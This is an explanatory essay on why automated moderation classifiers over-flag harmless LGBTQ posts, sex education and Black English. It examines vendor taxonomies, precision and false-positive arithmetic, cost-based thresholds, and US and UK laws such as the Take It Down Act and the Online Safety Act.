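# Why Automated Filters Over-flag LGBTQ Content, Sexual Health and Black English

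## How content classifiers work and what counts as over-flagging

Content moderation means finding posts, pictures and messages that break a platform's rules and acting on them. Large platforms do much of the finding with classifiers, programs that assign a category or score to a text or image. A toxicity classifier scores text for rudeness, abuse or hate. An NSFW ("not safe for work") classifier scores text or images for nudity and sexual content. Companies that run chatbots and image generators use similar programs to check users' requests and the model's output.

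Over-flagging happens when a classifier marks harmless material as violating. "Harmless" usually means allowed by the platform's own written policy, so a filter over-flags if it flags a breastfeeding photograph that the rules allow.

Much of the research concerns identity terms, reclaimed slurs and Black English. Identity terms are words that name a group, such as "gay", "transgender" or "Muslim". "I'm gay" is a common example of a harmless sentence that filters flag, and Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, give the usual explanation, which is that such words appear so often in hostile comments online. A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use among themselves without contempt. A mild example is "queer", which was mainly an insult for decades but is now an ordinary word in "we're having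 a queer film night". Black English (African American English, or AAE, in the research) is the variety that many Black Americans speak, and it has its own regular grammar. In the harmless sentence "he be working Saturdays", the "be" marks a habit, meaning that he usually works Saturdays.

Platforms have filtered content automatically for many years, at first with spam filters, keyword blacklists and hash matching, which finds copies of files already identified as illegal. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), written for the digital rights group EFF, recounts that Facebook still described its use of AI against extremist material as "fairly recent" in 2017. In 2020, the pandemic reduced the number of human moderators just as social media use jumped, and platforms relied on automation. York and McSherry now treat automated moderation as permanent. They also acknowledge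 that it can spare badly paid people from looking at horrific material all day.

### From written policy to action

Meta's *Adult nudity and sexual activity* policy for Facebook and Instagram bans "visible female nipples" but makes an exception for breastfeeding, so a woman may post a photograph of herself breastfeeding with a nipple visible. That exception takes up only a few words of Meta's moderation policies. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 26,000 words in those policies and about 3,000 in those of Bluesky, a smaller network.

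Before a classifier can judge posts, people have to turn the platform's policy into labeled examples it can learn from. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) describe the standard process in *Policy-as-Prompt*. Staff write guidelines for annotators, based on a taxonomy that lists and defines the categories. Annotators then sort example posts into those categories, and an exception in the policy can get lost at this step. If the taxonomy has a label for nudity but none for breastfeeding, a careful annotator will give a breastfeeding photograph and a pornographic one the same label, and the model can't learn the difference. Annotators also disagree with each other. When a company revises its guidelines, Palla and colleagues note, relabeling the old examples is often impractical, so a model can end up learning partly from rules that no longer apply.

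Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its outputs, until those outputs match the annotators' labels. Given a new photograph, the model returns a score, such as 0.83 for nudity, which roughly measures how closely the picture resembles those that annotators labeled as nudity. The written exception for breastfeeding affects the score only to the extent that annotators applied it in their labels.

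Scores for text work in a similar way. Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that appears often in the research, defines toxicity in *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion. It offers separate scores for categories including insults, profanity, identity attacks and sexually explicit language. The definition concerns how other people are likely to react to a comment, and a platform that uses the score has to decide how that relates to its own rules. The service will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

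The system treats an item as violating if its score is above a set threshold. Engineers commonly use a batch of labelled examples to choose a threshold that meets their target for acceptable errors. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes this procedure formally. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more harmless posts. One classifier can have several thresholds. Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, describes hate speech systems that send a post to a human reviewer at moderate confidence and remove it automatically only at very high confidence.

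At Meta, the model makes the prediction and a separate system chooses the action, such as deleting the post, showing it to fewer people, or sending it to reviewers. Meta then uses the reviewers' decisions for further training, according to its *How enforcement technology works* (2022). This makes the technology more accurate when the reviewers are right, but presumably also trains it to repeat mistakes they make often.

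Removal is the harshest of several outcomes. Under Meta's nudity policy, a picture of visible nipples in the context of gender confirmation surgery stays up, but only adults can see it and it carries a warning label. A medical picture of visible nipples gets the label without the age limit. An over-flagged post can therefore stay online but lose most of its audience. Chatbots and image generators refuse instead, either by declining the request or by blocking the finished text before the user sees it, usually without human review.

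### Word lists, trained classifiers and models that read the policy

The simplest filter is a word list, which flags any text containing a listed string. A list that includes "breast" flags a leaflet about breast cancer screening as well as a pornographic caption. Lists also miss content they should flag, because users get round them with small changes of spelling.

A trained classifier, the kind that scored the photograph above, can take surrounding words or visual details into account. But OpenAI wrote in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from what the labelled examples have in common. Users often can't tell which sort of filter has affected them. When Twitter searches for #gay and #bisexual returned few results, the company blamed an outdated algorithm that had wrongly treated posts with those hashtags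 as potentially offensive, according to the think tank New America.

More recently, platforms have begun giving a large language model the policy itself along with the post, and asking whether the post violates the policy. A policy team can then change a rule by editing text, without new labels or retraining. In principle this suits exceptions well, because the input includes wording such as "except in a breastfeeding context." Majumdar and colleagues found some support for this on Bluesky posts. Models given only the names and short descriptions of the forbidden categories flagged far more than human annotators did. Adding the detailed rules, including exceptions, roughly halved the flagging. But a model tuned for safety classification did much worse than the general model it was built from, and supplying the full policy did not close the gap.

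These systems are also sensitive to wording. Palla and colleagues cite experiments in which replacing paragraphs with bullet points noticeably changed a model's performance, and *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that small changes in a policy's phrasing can flip the decision on the same post. These systems also cost more to run. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform a model reasoning from the policy, and for some subjects it uses a small, fast classifier to pick out possible violations and the slower model to examine them.

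Meta is moving the same way. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), it says that people still write the policies and train the models. It also says that its newer systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, while making over 60% fewer mistakes as defined by Meta's own rules.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is a harmless item that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a violation that it misses. If 1% of 10,000 posts break the rules, a classifier that catches 95% of violations and flags 5% of harmless posts will flag 95 violations and 495 harmless posts.

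| | Violating | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 (false positives) | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 (false negatives) | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The false positive rate, the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags, is 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 95 out of 590, or about 16%, so about 84% of the flags are wrong. Recall, the share of violations caught, is 95%. Overall accuracy is also 95%, because the classifier sorts 9,500 of the 10,000 posts correctly. Kayyali advises anyone who hears that a classifier is "99% accurate" to ask which of these measures the company means.

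The low precision arises because harmless posts outnumber violating ones by 99 to 1, so flagging a small share of the harmless posts produces many more wrong flags than there are correct ones. If half of the 10,000 posts broke the rules, the same classifier would make 4,750 correct flags and 250 wrong ones, for a precision of 95%.

Majumdar and colleagues found a similar pattern in real posts. Among Bluesky posts that the platform had already labelled, the researchers judged about 84% to be violations, and the four models they compared most closely had a precision of 0.87 or 0.88. Among randomly drawn posts, of which 2.7% were violations, precision fell to between 0.31 and 0.55. Prevalence explains only part of the gap, because the models also caught a smaller share of the violations in the random set, which suggests that those were harder to spot. None of the models flagged any of 1,000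 posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities, but a filter can do well on such a test if the harmless posts are bland enough.

The imbalance is more extreme on Facebook, where Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.07 to 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. If we take that as a rough stand-in for the share of violating posts, the classifier in the table would be wrong in more than 98 of every 100 flags. Any system Meta runs must have a false positive rate far below 5%, or rely on further checks before Meta removes anything.

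For enforcement as a whole, the same report gives a precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so eight or nine actions in every hundred are mistaken. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a much smaller headline figure, stating that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced in the quarter. The two figures are compatible because the first counts mistakes as a share of everything Meta took action on, and the second as a share of everything people posted. With hundreds of billions of posts in a quarter, "less than 0.1%" could still mean hundreds of millions of wrong removals.

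Neither figure shows whose posts they were. Meta estimates precision by having people check a sample of the content it has acted on (*Precision*, 2025). That sample contains no harmless posts that the system left alone, so it can't be used to calculate a false positive rate, either overall or for any one group. Over-flagging research needs the comparison that Proebsting and colleagues define, which divides the false positive rate for harmless text related to a group by the rate for all harmless text. If a filter flags 10% of harmless posts about LGBTQ life and 5% of harmless posts overall, the ratio is 2.

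All of these numbers depend on someone's judgement about which posts are harmless, and that judgement can change. Measured nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% late in 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to changes in how the company trained its reviewers and organised their work, which altered how they labelled the samples.

### Classifier error and contested policy

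In January 2023 the Oversight Board, which can overrule Meta's moderation decisions, decided a case about two Instagram posts from an American couple who identify as transgender and non-binary. The pictures showed one or both of them bare-chested, with tape or hands over their nipples. The captions discussed transgender healthcare and asked for donations towards one partner's top surgery, an operation to create a flatter chest. According to the Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023), automated systems flagged the second post three times, the last two times using an adult nudity classifier. Human reviewers cleared it twice, but the third time a reviewer removed it for sexual solicitation.

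One complaint about this removal is that it broke Meta's own rules, and Meta agreed once the Board took up the case. The nipples were covered, and Meta told the Board that the posts would have been allowed even with visible nipples because the captions and hashtags made the non-binary context explicit. The flag was therefore a false positive under Meta's policy, and the reviewer who acted on it made a second mistake.

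An otherwise identical photograph might show a woman who is not transgender, with her nipples uncovered and no protest, breastfeeding or medical context. The Oversight Board pointed out that Meta would prohibit this image but permit the same one from someone who identifies as non-binary. A classifier that flags the woman's picture is working correctly, and the table above would count the flag among the 95. Her complaint would have to be that the policy presumes women's breasts are sexual but doesn't presume the same of men's. Better training data would not resolve that complaint, because a more accurate classifier would only remove her picture more reliably.

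Meta defends the rule largely as a way to prevent the spread of intimate images without consent and to protect minors whose age is unclear. The Board accepted most of these aims as legitimate but found the restrictions disproportionate, and recommended criteria that do not discriminate by sex or gender. The published policy still contains the phrase "visible female nipples".

The two complaints are harder to separate when a company has more than one version of its policy. Meta's public rule on implicit solicitation required an offer of something sexual. Its internal guidance for reviewers was much broader, and let a link to a fundraising page count as the offer and a breast covered by a hand count as a sexually suggestive pose. Meta admitted that reviewers who followed this guidance too literally would remove innocent posts. A classifier trained on those reviewers' labels would learn to flag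 the same posts, and would score well on any test graded against those labels. Where the two versions differ, the public one is the fairer standard for judging over-flagging, because it is the only one the person posting could have read.

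## How the categories explicit, suggestive and adult carry sexual norms

Many sites and apps use classifiers built by others. They either download a free one or rent one through a moderation API, a commercial service that returns flags or scores for the text or images they send it. Either way, they adopt the classifier's taxonomy. Most taxonomies are public, so anyone can read what a classifier's developer treats as sexual.

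Google Cloud's SafeSearch and Amazon's Rekognition both check images. Rekognition's labels appear in *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response*, from Amazon Web Services. Microsoft includes a content filter for text and images with the AI models it hosts, and OpenAI runs a free moderation service for text and images. notAI-tech's *NudeNet* is a free program that finds body parts in photographs and draws boxes round them. Llama Guard, described in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, is a downloadable model that checks users' messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies. Its categories largely follow a list of hazards from MLCommons, a consortium that sets AI benchmarks.

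| Taxonomy | Sexual content covers | Sex education and health | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSearch | "Adult": nudity, pornography, sexual activities. "Racy": "skimpy or sheer clothing", "lewd or provocative poses" | No exclusion; a separate score for medical images | Not in the wording |
| Rekognition | "Explicit"; "Non-Explicit Nudity of Intimate parts and Kissing"; "Swimwear or Underwear" | No label for either | Separate female and male labels for nipples, genitals and swimwear |
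| Microsoft's filter | "anatomical organs and genitals, romantic relationships and sexual acts" | Mostly "safe", a grade that customers can't block | Not in the wording |
| NudeNet | Body parts, exposed or covered | No class for either | Separate female and male breasts; covered breasts and genitals for women only |
| OpenAI's moderation service | "Content meant to arouse sexual excitement"; promotion of sexual services | Excluded by definition | Not in the wording |
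| Llama Guard 4, long wording | "depictions of nude adults", erotic descriptions, explicit sex acts | No exclusion | Not in the wording |
| MLCommons hazard list | Pornography and erotic chat | Information and clinical description allowed | Not in the wording |

### Sex education, health and sexual orientation

OpenAI defines its category by the content's purpose. A leaflet about contraception isn't meant to arouse anyone, so it would fall outside the definition even without the exclusion of "sex education and wellness".

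Microsoft uses a much wider category, which includes romantic relationships and acts described in "affectionate terms", and then narrows it by grading severity as safe, low, medium or high. Material from education, medicine and science counts as safe, as do mentions of romantic relations. But "medical prescriptions and diagnosis" appear under low, next to personal accounts of sexual problems and trauma. A woman's post about her treatment for pain during sex could therefore be graded safe or low. In its table, Microsoft calls the setting that flags everything from low upwards the "least restrictive", though it flags the most content. Any customer who uses that setting will flag the woman's post if it is graded low.

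*BingoGuard* (2025), a research model that also grades severity, classes sex education as sexual content. It lists "educational resources about sexual wellness" as an example of level 1 sexual content, which poses a "low risk of harm". That rating is well below pornography's, but a site that blocks all four levels would block these resources too.

Llama Guard shows how much the definition of one label can vary. MLCommons objects only to pornography and erotic chat, and lets a chatbot give information about sex or even encourage consensual sex. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* (2025) shortens the category to "Responses that contain erotica". Meta's longer wording adds "depictions of nude adults", with no exception for health or art, so it covers an anatomical drawing of a naked man that the shorter wording would not. Developers can rewrite the description, so a health charity could add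 the missing exception. They can also supply only the words "Sexual Content", which leaves the model to rely on its training.

Distinctions also disappear when researchers merge categories. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a small classifier that merges three categories MLCommons keeps separate: sexually explicit content, sex crimes and child sexual abuse material. The merger gives each class enough training examples, but it also puts consensual erotica and rape under the same label. Child sexual abuse material always gets the highest severity.

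*SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, translates the labels of an older dataset into the MLCommons list. It puts race, religion, gender and age under hate, but puts "Sex Orientation" under sexual content, together with erotica. Hostility towards gay people can therefore count as sexual material, while hostility towards Muslims counts as hate. A classifier trained on labels like these would presumably learn that being gay is a sexual subject. However, the dataset is meant for testing model safety, so the mapping doesn't show that any filter removes harmless posts about being gay.

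The low-severity grade in Microsoft's hate category includes "positive characterization or protection of the Identity groups". Read literally, this would make a post praising transgender people a mild case of hate. Yet Microsoft uses a statement that Black people should not be killed by police as an example of a safe sentence. An annotator who had read both could reasonably grade a pride post as safe or low-severity.

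### The same pose, a man and a woman

NudeNet has separate classes for exposed female and exposed male breasts. This need not imply a judgement, because the program only labels what it detects. The covered classes are harder to explain as neutral description, because there is one for female breasts under clothing but none for male breasts.

The moderation company Hive publishes unusually detailed definitions in *Visual Moderation*, which counts visible female nipples as NSFW and shirtless men as merely suggestive. To apply those rules, an annotator must first decide whether the person is a man or a woman. Clothes don't settle this, since Hive's female swimwear class excludes men "even if wearing revealing or feminine swimwear". For someone who has both breasts and male genitalia, visible nipples count as female. Hive gives no rule for a trans man who hasn't had chest surgery, so annotators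 presumably go by how he looks. Hive's definitions cover only what is visible in a picture, so they can't include an allowance like Meta's for non-binary people, which depends on what they say about themselves in a caption.

Suppose a man in swimming trunks and a woman in a bikini each stand by a pool with their hands on their hips. The table classifies images of them, and some variations, under the written definitions of Rekognition and of Sightengine's *Nudity Detection*, a commercial service with seven levels from "none" to "sexual activity". The entries are not measured scores.

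| Picture | Rekognition labels | Sightengine level |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in a bikini, by a pool | Female swimwear | Mildly suggestive |
| Man in trunks, by a pool | Male swimwear; exposed male nipple ("non-explicit") | Mildly suggestive |
| Woman in trunks only, by a pool | Exposed female nipple ("explicit") | Erotica |
| Woman in a bikini, in a living room | Female swimwear | Mildly suggestive |
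| Man in trunks, in a living room | Male swimwear; exposed male nipple ("non-explicit") | Suggestive |

The Rekognition and Sightengine taxonomies treat a man and a woman in ordinary swimwear almost equally, though Rekognition gives the man an extra label because trunks leave his nipples visible. When the woman wears only the same trunks, in the same pose and surroundings, Rekognition puts her under "Explicit", the category that also holds genitals and sex acts. Sightengine puts her three levels above the man.

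Sightengine also has a modesty rule for men, based on location. It rates a fully bare male chest indoors as "suggestive" unless there's a pool, so a shirtless man is rated one level higher in his living room than he would be outdoors. A woman in a bikini keeps the same rating indoors, unless an annotator decides that it shows a "very revealing" cleavage, which would put her above the man.

### From a definition to a score

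An older version of NudeNet shows how a judgement about modesty can affect a filter's scores. notAI-tech described one class as "Provocative, but covered Breast; Female" without explaining when a covered breast is provocative. Anyone labelling pictures by that description has to guess, and their guess will depend on what they are used to seeing.

Imagine 100 nearly identical photographs of women in tight sweaters. Annotators in one office mark 60 of them as provocative. Each label is a plain yes or no, which leaves no trace of how unsure the annotator was. During training, the classifier looks for a score *p* that fits those labels as closely as possible. With a standard method, that means minimising

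−0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *p* = 0.6. The next woman in a tight sweater therefore gets a score of about 0.6. If annotators in another office had marked only 20 of the photographs, she would get about 0.2.

A threshold turns this difference into different treatment. Cloudinary's *Programmable Media* documents an image service built on Rekognition with a default threshold of 0.5. At that setting, only the first office's classifier would flag the sweater. Its score of 0.6 reflects how often a particular group of people called such pictures provocative, which is easy to forget when the score is written as a decimal.

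Automatic labelling makes it harder to trace whose judgement a label reflects. An online community labelled 12,000 images for the first NudeNet detector. Its successor learned from 160,000 images labelled by software, partly using heat maps that show which parts of a picture most influenced a classifier. NudeNet's current documentation gives class names without descriptions and no longer includes the word "provocative", but the covered-breast class still exists only for women. *ProGuard* (2025), a research project on moderating text and images, labels its images by a majority vote of three AI models. One of its categories is "inappropriate or explicit sexual display", and it is unclear whose idea of "inappropriate" the models apply.

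Customers can also change the outcome at the last step, by adjusting the settings for each category. Cloudinary's sample settings flag female swimwear only at a score of 0.85 or higher, turn off "Revealing Clothes", and leave most other categories at 0.5. Used as written, they would treat men's swimwear more strictly than women's. The sample is probably meant to demonstrate the syntax, but it shows that a filter can use a biased taxonomy without being biased in the same direction.

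Reading a category's definition can't establish how a model behaves. The model may flag sex education that the definition excludes, or miss kisses that it has a label for. Overall test results don't settle this either. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports a score of 0.950 out of 1 for the sexual category on text, the highest of any category, on a measure that combines precision and recall across all thresholds. The model evidently separates sexual text from other text well, at least as OpenAI's labels define it. But if only a few of the test samples were sex education, the model could get most of those wrong and still score about as high. Measuring how it handles sex education requires tests on that material specifically.

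### The argument over neutral labels

Critics argue that these taxonomies make one culture's modesty rules the default everywhere and treat female and queer bodies as sexual in themselves. The wording supports the first claim well, because nobody can apply "lewd", "provocative" or "sensitive body areas" without some prior idea of what is decent. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) handles this problem in an early hazard list by relying on "international norms" instead of going country by country. But that list includes prostitution among sex-related crimes, although it is legal in several countries. The examples in the later list include sex trafficking and no longer mention prostitution.

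The complaint about female bodies also has support, since Rekognition, Hive and Sightengine all rate a woman's nipple more severely than a man's. The documents offer less support for the complaint about queer people. Rekognition's "Kissing on the Lips" label applies to any couple, and Hive classifies a kiss without tongue as clean regardless of who is kissing. Only a test on pictures could show whether two men kissing get a higher score than a man and a woman. If they do, the cause must lie in the labelling or the training data.

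Defenders answer that every platform has to draw a line somewhere, and that many users and parents want it drawn at nudity or before it. For example, Microsoft's *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users* quotes a member of the team behind EdChat, a chatbot for schools in South Australia, who called the filter "a must-have". That is good evidence that schools want a filter, but not that they want one that grades fashion modelling as mildly sexual, as Microsoft's does.

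Vendors also stress that customers set the rules. AWS gives the example of a customer who filters nudity but allows suggestive pictures, and in *Amazon Rekognition Content Moderation* it advertises separate rules for "different geographies, target audiences, time of day". MLCommons treats sexual content as a hazard only in some contexts, and lets testers leave it out for products where erotica is welcome.

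The option to filter by individual class matters only to the extent that customers use it. Hive notes that "many customers do not moderate on these classes individually", and advises that a few broad classes are enough to catch sexual content. AWS has separate migration instructions for customers who filter only by top-level category. A customer who blocks "Explicit" on Rekognition bans women's nipples but allows men's, perhaps without having thought about the distinction.

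The best defence of gendered labels is that most people in many countries see a topless woman differently from a topless man, so a filter that ignored this would be bad at predicting complaints. This is plausible, but it is an empirical claim about particular populations, and neither Hive nor Sightengine publishes a survey alongside its definitions. Even if the claim is right, it doesn't follow that a platform should enforce the majority's reaction, least of all on a breast cancer forum. Vendors also go beyond neutral description. AWS's *ModerationLabel* introduces its labels, which cover a man in swimming trunks, as types of "inappropriate, unwanted, or offensive content".

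Narrower categories are one possible solution. AWS (2024) added 26 labels and a third tier to Rekognition's hierarchy. It removed the top-level category "Suggestive" and made labels within it more literal. "Barechested Male" became "Exposed Male Nipple", and "Sexual Situations" became "Kissing on the Lips". This is an improvement because people who disagree about whether a kiss is sexual can still agree that a picture shows one. Annotators have less to guess, and a platform that allows kissing can ignore the label. But someone still has to group the narrow labels, and AWS puts the male nipple and the kiss under one heading and the female nipple under a more serious one.

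Categories based on setting or purpose also have problems. Sightengine reports whether a scene is at a beach or pool, which helps platforms that want to allow swimwear there, but the idea that a bare chest is more acceptable near water is itself a modesty rule. OpenAI's test of purpose suits text, where the writer's aim is often clear, but it is harder to apply to images, because a photograph of a breast taken for a doctor can look exactly like one taken for a lover.

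The rating of nude art depends on who counts as an artist. Sightengine rates nudes in "known paintings" as suggestive, but puts drawings "not typically considered 'art'" in the same classes as nude photographs. A famous nude in a museum therefore gets a milder rating than a similar drawing by an unknown queer illustrator.

A narrow class can prevent false alarms on health material if it exists and the customer knows about it. Hive's general NSFW class includes textbook illustrations of genitalia but its "realistic" NSFW class doesn't, so a sex education site could avoid false alarms on those illustrations by using the "realistic" class. Hive has no such class for breastfeeding, and its guide doesn't mention it, although it does specify that a person drinking from an udder isn't animal sexual content. A photograph of a nursing mother falls under the ordinary rule for female nipples.

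A taxonomy could easily drop the gender rule by using one label for any exposed nipple. Rekognition customers can already get the same effect by treating the two labels alike. With a single label, a company that wanted to ban only women's nipples would have to write that distinction into its own rules, where its users could dispute it.

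## Why platforms accept more false alarms for sexual content

A platform sets its flagging threshold based on which mistake it considers worse. If it considers a missed violation far worse than a wrongly flagged post, it has a reason to flag posts that are probably harmless.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a post has a probability *p* of breaking the rules. Flagging it does damage only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − *p*) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. Leaving it up does damage only if it is a violation, so the expected cost of that is *p* × C_miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

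*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a more general version that also allows for costs when the decision is correct. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because a fraud would cost the bank much more than an annoyed customer would.

If missing a violation and raising a false alarm are equally bad, the platform should flag a post when the chance that it breaks the rules is above 50%. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 5%, and the platform should flag a post that has a 94% chance of being harmless, because the remaining 6% is above the threshold.

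Platforms rarely publish their thresholds or how they weigh misses against false alarms, so the claim that they accept more false alarms for sexual content rests mostly on their incentives. A published threshold can also mislead, because the formula needs a true probability and a classifier's score may not be one. Elkan shows how to correct for one common cause, a difference in prevalence. Suppose a developer trained a classifier on pictures of which half were violations, and a platform uses it where only 1% are. If nothing else differs, a score of 0.5 means a true probability of 0.01. A platform that flags at 0.5 is then acting as if a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm. To flag at a true probability of 0.05, it would need a raw-score threshold of about 0.84, which would look strict.

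### The case for a low threshold

The case for accepting more false alarms is clearest for child sexual abuse material, since every copy that stays online harms the child again. But *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, from the American think tank AEI, points out that the difficulty is identifying the material without ruining the lives of people wrongly accused. A platform could reasonably hide a picture even when the probability that it shows abuse is low, and require a much higher probability before reporting anyone to the police.

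Intimate images shared without consent can also do severe harm. Cole (2026), in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports a 15-year sentence for a man whose crimes involved real and AI-generated sexual images of numerous victims and threats of violence against them. Consent isn't visible in a photograph, so an NSFW classifier can detect nudity but can't tell whether the person agreed to publication. Lowering the classifier's threshold therefore catches more of these images only by flagging more nudity of every kind.

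Advanced Television's *Ofcom sets out online safety guidance* (2023) reports that children first see pornography at age 13 on average, that 27% have seen some by age 11, and that 79% have come across violent pornography before turning 18. These figures are good reasons to keep pornography away from children, but weaker reasons for a very low threshold, because the pictures that score between 0.05 and 0.5 are presumably the ones that look least like pornography.

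A more general argument is that misses are harder to undo than false alarms. A platform can restore a post it removed by mistake, but it can't recall saved copies of a post it should have removed. The strength of this argument depends on whether appeals work. EFF says that in the Arabic-speaking world, researchers find the paths to remedy have "all but collapsed". Even a successful appeal is of little use if the post advertised an event that has already taken place. Repeated flags can also get an account suspended, so its owner loses more than one post.

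Commercial incentives also push platforms to accept more false alarms. An advertiser whose advert appears beside pornography may stop advertising there, but no advertiser will notice that a breastfeeding photograph is missing. Apple's App Store bans overtly sexual apps and requires apps that carry users' posts to have a way to filter objectionable material. Losing its place in the store could cost a company more than almost any false alarm. Apple removed Tumblr in November 2018 after child abuse images got past the site's filters, and a few weeks later Tumblr banned most adult content.

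### What the law requires

Legal liability is a large part of what a platform risks when its filter misses sexual content, but the main American and British laws differ in how much lawful adult material they cover.

| Law | What it requires or forbids | Reach over lawful adult content |
|---|---|---|
| FOSTA-SESTA (US, 2018) | Forbids facilitating sex trafficking, or running a service with intent to promote prostitution | None over nudity or sex education as such |
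| Take It Down Act (US, 2025) | Removal of a reported nonconsensual intimate image, and known identical copies, within 48 hours | None intended, though a mistaken or false report can reach it |
| Online Safety Act (UK, 2023), illegal content | Proportionate measures against listed illegal content, and swift removal of illegal content once the platform knows of it | None |
| Online Safety Act, children | Systems to keep pornography from children, including age checks unless the platform bans it for everyone | Covers pornography, but lets adults see it |

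FOSTA-SESTA is a pair of statutes that narrowed Section 230, the American law that generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) describes them as an attempt to make platforms criminally liable for facilitating sex trafficking. Although the statutes don't require a nudity filter, they give platforms a reason to remove anything resembling an offer of sex, and rules against such offers are easy to misapply. A Meta reviewer removed the couple's fundraiser for top surgery under such a rule.

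The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) applies when the person in an image, or someone acting for them, sends the platform a signed request. The platform doesn't have to scan new uploads, and it can find identical copies by hash matching, without judging what is sexual. But it faces more legal risk from leaving an image up than from removing it. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. According to *Covered platforms are you ready to take it down*, by the law firm Reed Smith, a single complaint showing that an image stayed up after a valid request is enough to prove a violation. A platform that removes an image in good faith, based on facts that make its publication look unlawful, is protected from liability even if the image turns out to be lawful.

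If these were the only costs, C_false and the threshold would both be zero, at least for reported images. The Regulatory Review predicts over-removal for this reason, and adds that the person who posted the image has no right to file a counter-notice. The prediction is plausible, but the removal duty took effect only in May 2026 and the essay has no data on removals. The Act's exceptions for medical and educational uses protect people from prosecution but do not appear in the section on removal. The Act also takes its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 statute that lists the female nipple but not the male one, so the contested norm in the vendors' taxonomies is also in federal law.

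In Britain, the *Online Safety Act 2023* regulates lawful pornography directly, but only to protect children. Ofcom's *Guidance on Content Harmful to Children* (2025) is much narrower than most NSFW taxonomies, defining pornography as material produced "solely or principally for the purpose of sexual arousal". It lists breastfeeding, anatomical diagrams, sex education for children and nude art as examples outside the definition, so the definition doesn't require a platform to remove a breastfeeding photograph. Written erotica is also exempt. Ofcom also tells platforms they may let adults share pornography and must have particular regard to freedom of expression.

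The Online Safety Act might still encourage platforms to accept more false alarms. A platform that allows pornography needs "highly effective" age checks, while one that bans it for all users is exempt from that requirement. The second platform must still keep pornography from children, and a classifier is the obvious tool. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* finds that the direct costs of checking ages are not prohibitive, but that many pornography services have lost traffic and therefore revenue. A general social network that earns little from adult material could easily decide that a ban is simpler.

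Ofcom has begun enforcing the rules on age checks for pornography. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* reports that Ofcom fined First Time Videos £80,000 for publishing its own pornography without adequate age checks, and that it opened an investigation of Pornhub's provider in September 2026.

### One threshold, two groups

A low threshold can affect two groups very differently. Suppose a classifier gives each harmless post from groups A and B a score *p* between 0 and 1. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), are easier to work with than *p* itself. They are 0 when *p* is 0.5 and about −2.94 when *p* is 0.05. Suppose the log-odds of these posts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and a mean of −4 in group A and −3 in group B. Each group's false positive rate is the share of its curve that lies above the threshold.

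| Threshold | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | Ratio, B to A | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.003% | 0.13% | about 43 | 0.13 points |
| 0.05 | 15% | 48% | about 3.3 | 33 points |

At the higher threshold, the classifier flags about 3 of every 100,000 harmless posts from group A and 135 from group B. At the lower threshold, it flags roughly 14,600 and 47,800. The classifier gives the typical harmless post from group B a probability of 0.047, just under the lower threshold, so nearly half of the group's harmless posts score above it.

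Group B is now far worse off, both in absolute terms and in its gap with group A, even though the ratio has fallen from 43 to about 3. An audit that reported only ratios would record this as a great improvement in fairness. An audit needs to give both false positive rates, because neither the ratio nor the gap alone determines them.

The example exaggerates the damage a good classifier would do, because its harmless posts are so close to the threshold. Defenders of strict filtering can also point out that sexual images are among the easier images to classify. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested eight image classifiers. The classifiers' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was nearly 0.8 for sexual images and below 0.6 for hateful ones. But the researchers collected the images by searching for unsafe keywords, and about 40% of those they kept were unsafe,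 so the result is weak evidence of how well classifiers handle ordinary posts on a platform where violations are rare.

Group B's higher scores could be accurate, or the classifier could be overrating group B, for example because it learned to associate the word "gay" with abuse or pornography. If violating posts average one unit higher than harmless ones in each group, with the same spread, the scores are true probabilities when 2.9% of A's posts and 7.6% of B's are violations. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, but we can't use the false positive rates to find out because they are identical in both cases.

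### Whose costs, and which harm

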